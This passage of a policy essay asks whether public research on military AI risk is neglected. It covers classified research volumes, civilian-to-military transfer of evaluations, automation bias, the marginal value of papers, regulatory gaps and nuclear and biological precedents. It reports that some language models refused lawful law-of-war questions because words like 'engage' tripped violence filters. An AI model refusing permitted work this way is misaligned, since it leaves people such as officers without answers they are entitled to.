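But Galison's article also supports the objection that secret research may already fill the gap. He estimates that the body of classified material is five to ten times as large as the open literature in libraries. American officials made about 33 million classification decisions in 2001. At ten pages each, that is 330 million pages, compared with the roughly 60 million pages Harvard's libraries added in a year. *Secret Science*, a journal editorial, adds that secret science "most certainly rivals" all other major sectors of research in hours of work.

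Given these figures, an outsider who finds no study of a danger cannot conclude that no such study exists, but the figures are weak evidence that one does. More than 99 per cent of the 2001 decisions were derivative, meaning an official marked a document secret because it used information that was already secret. Many of the pages were probably cables, copies and records of troop movements. The estimate also predates nearly all of today's military AI.

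Research can also be independent without being public. In the JASON group, academic scientists with security clearances advise the US government. Advisers like these could tell the Pentagon that a targeting system is unsafe, and that might be enough to get it fixed. Their advice would not be enough to support an international rule, because other governments would have to trust the Pentagon's account of the evidence. So the case for public research is strongest for agreements between states and for laws that voters are meant to judge, and weaker for an army's own safety checks.

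### Findings that transfer from civilian AI

*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) observed that developers often test civilian uses of AI models openly while armed forces test theirs in secret, and that evaluations for military use were not widespread. A few public evaluations have appeared since. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics. One question is about the limits on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

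Johns and colleagues argue that civilian safety tests miss such questions and may reward the wrong behaviour. Some models refused to answer questions about lawful conduct, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their filters against violence. A civilian test might count such a refusal as a success, but it would not help an officer who needs to know when the rules forbid him to fire.

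However, the scores suggest that much does transfer. The best general-purpose models averaged about 95 per cent and the worst 81 per cent, and refusals were rare. Many of the 21 models were small or old by 2026, so newer ones would probably do better. A more serious limitation is that the test only measures whether a model can pick the right rule from three options. A model that knows the rule on excessive harm could still miscount the civilians when applying it.

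In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, raise a deeper objection to relying on civilian AI tests. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a technology, and engineers must then show that a particular system stays below that limit. The paper argues that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but dropped the limit. If so, an army cannot tell from a high score on a general test whether a model is safe enough for a particular job.

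Engineers who want to move civilian software into defence accept that there is a gap between the two. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on "software-defined defence", assumes that civilian technology is relevant and examines what engineers have to add, test or harden so that it still works when an enemy attacks it or cuts it off. For each capability, it separates what civilian work has validated from what is still an open problem. This seems more useful than asking whether civilian research transfers in general.

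Civilian research on human oversight probably transfers best to military uses. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines automation bias in incidents with Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. Drivers, pilots and missile crews do very different jobs, but all can make obvious mistakes when they rely on automation. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. People who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to distrust it, while people who knew a little tended to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. Training designed for hospital staff might therefore help soldiers too.

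Error rates transfer from civilian to military uses much less well than findings about human behavior. An army can learn from a hospital study that tired people accept bad advice, but not how often a detector will mistake a bus for a military truck through smoke. Measuring that requires testing the detector in smoke, preferably with tired operators.

### Whether research reaches decision-makers

Some research has reached diplomats. Psychologists were studying automation bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and the term now appears in the American political declaration on military AI, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. A Lawfare review of Deeks's book mentions two cases in which public pushback led a security agency to change its plans. Pushback is not research, but critics are more persuasive when they have research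 to cite.

It is harder to credit research for the promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller see a near-consensus internationally on keeping this control. But if Singer is right that leaders never wanted to hand over the decision, they could easily have made the promises without any research. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship also suggests that armed forces can ignore what researchers already know.

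A more worrying possibility is that research reaches the wrong people. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear physicists agreed to stop publishing on fission. Galison says the effect was immediate, and that German scientists spent the war struggling with heavy water when graphite would have been far more useful for their reactors. A mistaken German measurement also turned them away from graphite, so the silence was probably only part of the reason. Similarly, a paper listing the conditions in which a target detector fails would help an enemy hide from it, but a paper on how to design tests for those failures would reveal much less.

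Research may also make weapons look more legitimate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that loose safety language lends military AI a "veneer of safety" and so speeds up its adoption. Even careful research can have this effect. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more believable, and a government could treat that as advice, whatever the researchers intended. The same finding could help other governments prepare for such a threat, so it isn't obvious that the researchers should have withheld it.

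The funder Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives an example of how possible harm reduces a grant's value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20, so each unit of benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. The grant may still be worth making, but a funder who can choose should prefer the test method to the list of weaknesses.

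### The value of one more paper

The number of papers in a field is a poor guide to whether it needs more, because a few papers can answer the main questions and thousands can repeat each other. A funder should consider how much good one more study would do.

The value of additional research usually falls as a field grows, because researchers tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes as a rule of thumb that the total benefit from a field with many different problems grows with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 100 papers to 200 would do as much good as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If a field has *n* papers, the value of one more is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. One piece of evidence is that US spending on drug research has grown exponentially while new drugs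 have arrived at a fairly steady pace.

Suppose military AI has 100 risk papers and an equally important civilian field has 10,000 (both numbers are invented). If the value of a new paper is inversely proportional to the number already written, one more military paper is worth 100 times as much as one more civilian paper.

If secrecy and weak oversight make the military paper only a fiftieth as likely as the civilian paper to change policy, its advantage falls to 100 ÷ 50, or two, so it is still the better choice. If it were only one two-hundredth as likely, the civilian paper would be worth twice as much as the military one.

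The result also depends on how quickly returns fall. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but closer to square-root returns in young ones. If returns follow a square root, the value of adding one more paper to a field of *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*.

| How total benefit grows | Value of a military paper relative to a civilian one | The same, if it is a fiftieth as likely to change policy |
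|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm of the number of papers | 100 | 2 |
| With the square root of the number of papers | 10 | 0.2 |

If both fields followed the square-root rule, the civilian paper would be worth five times as much after the discount. A funder would need to know which rule applies, but nobody has measured this for military AI.

The discount of a fiftieth is also a guess, though not an absurd one. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the ease of making progress rarely differs by more than a factor of 100 between problems. With a discount of a hundredth, the logarithmic rule would make the two papers equally valuable.

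*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* questions whether a field's neglect is a good reason to work on it. A field may be small because other funders know something that makes work in it less useful, in which case a low count is a reason for caution. Returns may also increase as a field grows, at least for a while. For example, persuading one more legislator may achieve nothing until a bill is close to a majority. The essay recommends looking for subjects that are neglected for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do.

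Military AI seems to be neglected for two kinds of reason. The EU's civilian-only funding rule kept some researchers away regardless of how useful their work would have been, while secrecy deters them partly by making their work harder to do and easier to ignore. A research shortage caused by the funding rule is therefore a much better reason to spend money than one caused by secrecy.

The value of additional research also differs between topics within military AI, and the figures donors use to argue that the field is neglected are too coarse to show these differences.

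### How missing research could weaken rules

One danger is that governments write rules that nobody can test. Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, while Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* finds that neither phrase comes with usable measurements. It also criticises an influential definition of autonomous weapons that covers only systems able to expand their abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. That definition would leave out most of the weapons armies now use. British guidance from 2024 is better because it proposes certification and outside audits, but it is not binding and does not settle how to check a model that keeps changing.

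Khlaaf and Myers West describe how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. People could dispute the number, but they could also test a reactor design against it. AI systems that pick targets have no agreed equivalent limit.

Some tests are missing as well. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of generative AI, found that current safety test suites have no tests for failures of several autonomous systems working together, and calls this the largest gap for defence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect, and so may not be able to try every foreseeable condition. More research would help with both problems, but it would help less with the definitions, because governments sometimes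 disagree about a word for political reasons, as they have over "identify".

Regulators may also come to depend on vendors and armed forces for their facts. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) is a white paper by the German defence manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. In one of its scenarios, AI on a submarine cannot tell whether a fishing boat is civilian or military because the boat carries a harpoon. A heat map shows the operator which parts of the image influenced the software, and the operator sees what went wrong. The white paper concludes that careful design and explanations like this can support people substantially and fit well with ethical principles.

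The idea is sensible, but the scenario illustrates it without testing it. A regulator who had only this white paper would not know how often a heat map misleads a tired or hurried operator. An independent team could find out using volunteers and public photographs of ships.

Defence officials led the early efforts to regulate military AI, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*. Erskine and Miller write that armed forces increasingly rely on models from companies that gain commercially from talk of an AI race. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. Legislators can't decide this well if the only estimates come from the companies selling the models and the armed forces buying them.

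Vendors can sometimes check governments, though. Deeks includes technology companies and foreign allies among the outsiders who could restrain security agencies, because they know about the tools and the agencies need their help. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company may try to do this, and what it may lose by trying.

A third possible harm is that nobody outside government examines the procedures for a crisis. Erskine and Miller write that limits on AI in decisions to go to war have "rarely even made it onto the negotiating table". Their reasons are that the discussions are secret, the software looks harmless because it doesn't fire anything, and governments guard their right to decide when to fight.

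Fujimoto and Benz warn that a military AI system could cause an accident that another country mistakes for an attack. Governments normally clear up such misunderstandings by presenting evidence until both sides accept an explanation. If the engineers can't explain what the model did or promise that it won't happen again, the other country has little reason to believe them. Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree on how to communicate about AI failures before deploying autonomous weapons.

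Outsiders could help without seeing secrets by writing several versions of a message explaining an AI accident and testing them on retired officials from rival countries. Insiders may already have done something similar, since armed forces run many exercises. But people who wrote a procedure together may share the assumption that makes it fail, and a rival's former diplomat is more likely to notice that assumption.

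All three harms are plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of missing research leading to a bad rule on military AI. The dependence on vendors has the best support, because it already shows in who writes about these systems and who supplies them. The harm from unexamined crisis procedures is the hardest to check, because outsiders do not know the procedures.

### Nuclear and biological weapons as precedents

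In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Ash Carter and colleagues at Harvard wrote a report on who would control the weapons for a proliferation task force funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. That November, shortly before publication, Carter presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". Within about a month the senators had built a consensus, and Carter helped draft what became known as the Nunn–Lugar Act.

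The act paid for former Soviet states to dismantle and secure their weapons. By 2013 the programme had helped to eliminate more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker and uses the story to show what grants can achieve, so it has some interest in presenting it as a success. The two senators and their staff were also already working on a similar plan, so the report may have sped up the law more than it caused it. Even so, this is a strong case of public research affecting nuclear security, and it took one good report and an introduction to the right people rather than a large literature.

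Research on how to verify the ban on biological weapons had less success. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system. In 1992 and 1993, government experts assessed 21 possible ways to check compliance, and outside scientists published their own proposals. Diplomats then negotiated for years over a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk.

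Better detection methods might have weakened the American objection. But the negotiators already had enough studies, and more would probably not have persuaded companies to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

The Nunn–Lugar Act needed votes in one legislature and offered money to the countries whose weapons it covered, whereas the biological protocol needed rival governments and private companies to accept inspections. A law requiring the Pentagon to measure the error rates of its targeting software would be more like the Nunn–Lugar Act, while inspections of Chinese and American military models would be more like the protocol. Research on error rates therefore has a better chance of changing policy soon, even if inspections would do more good in the end.
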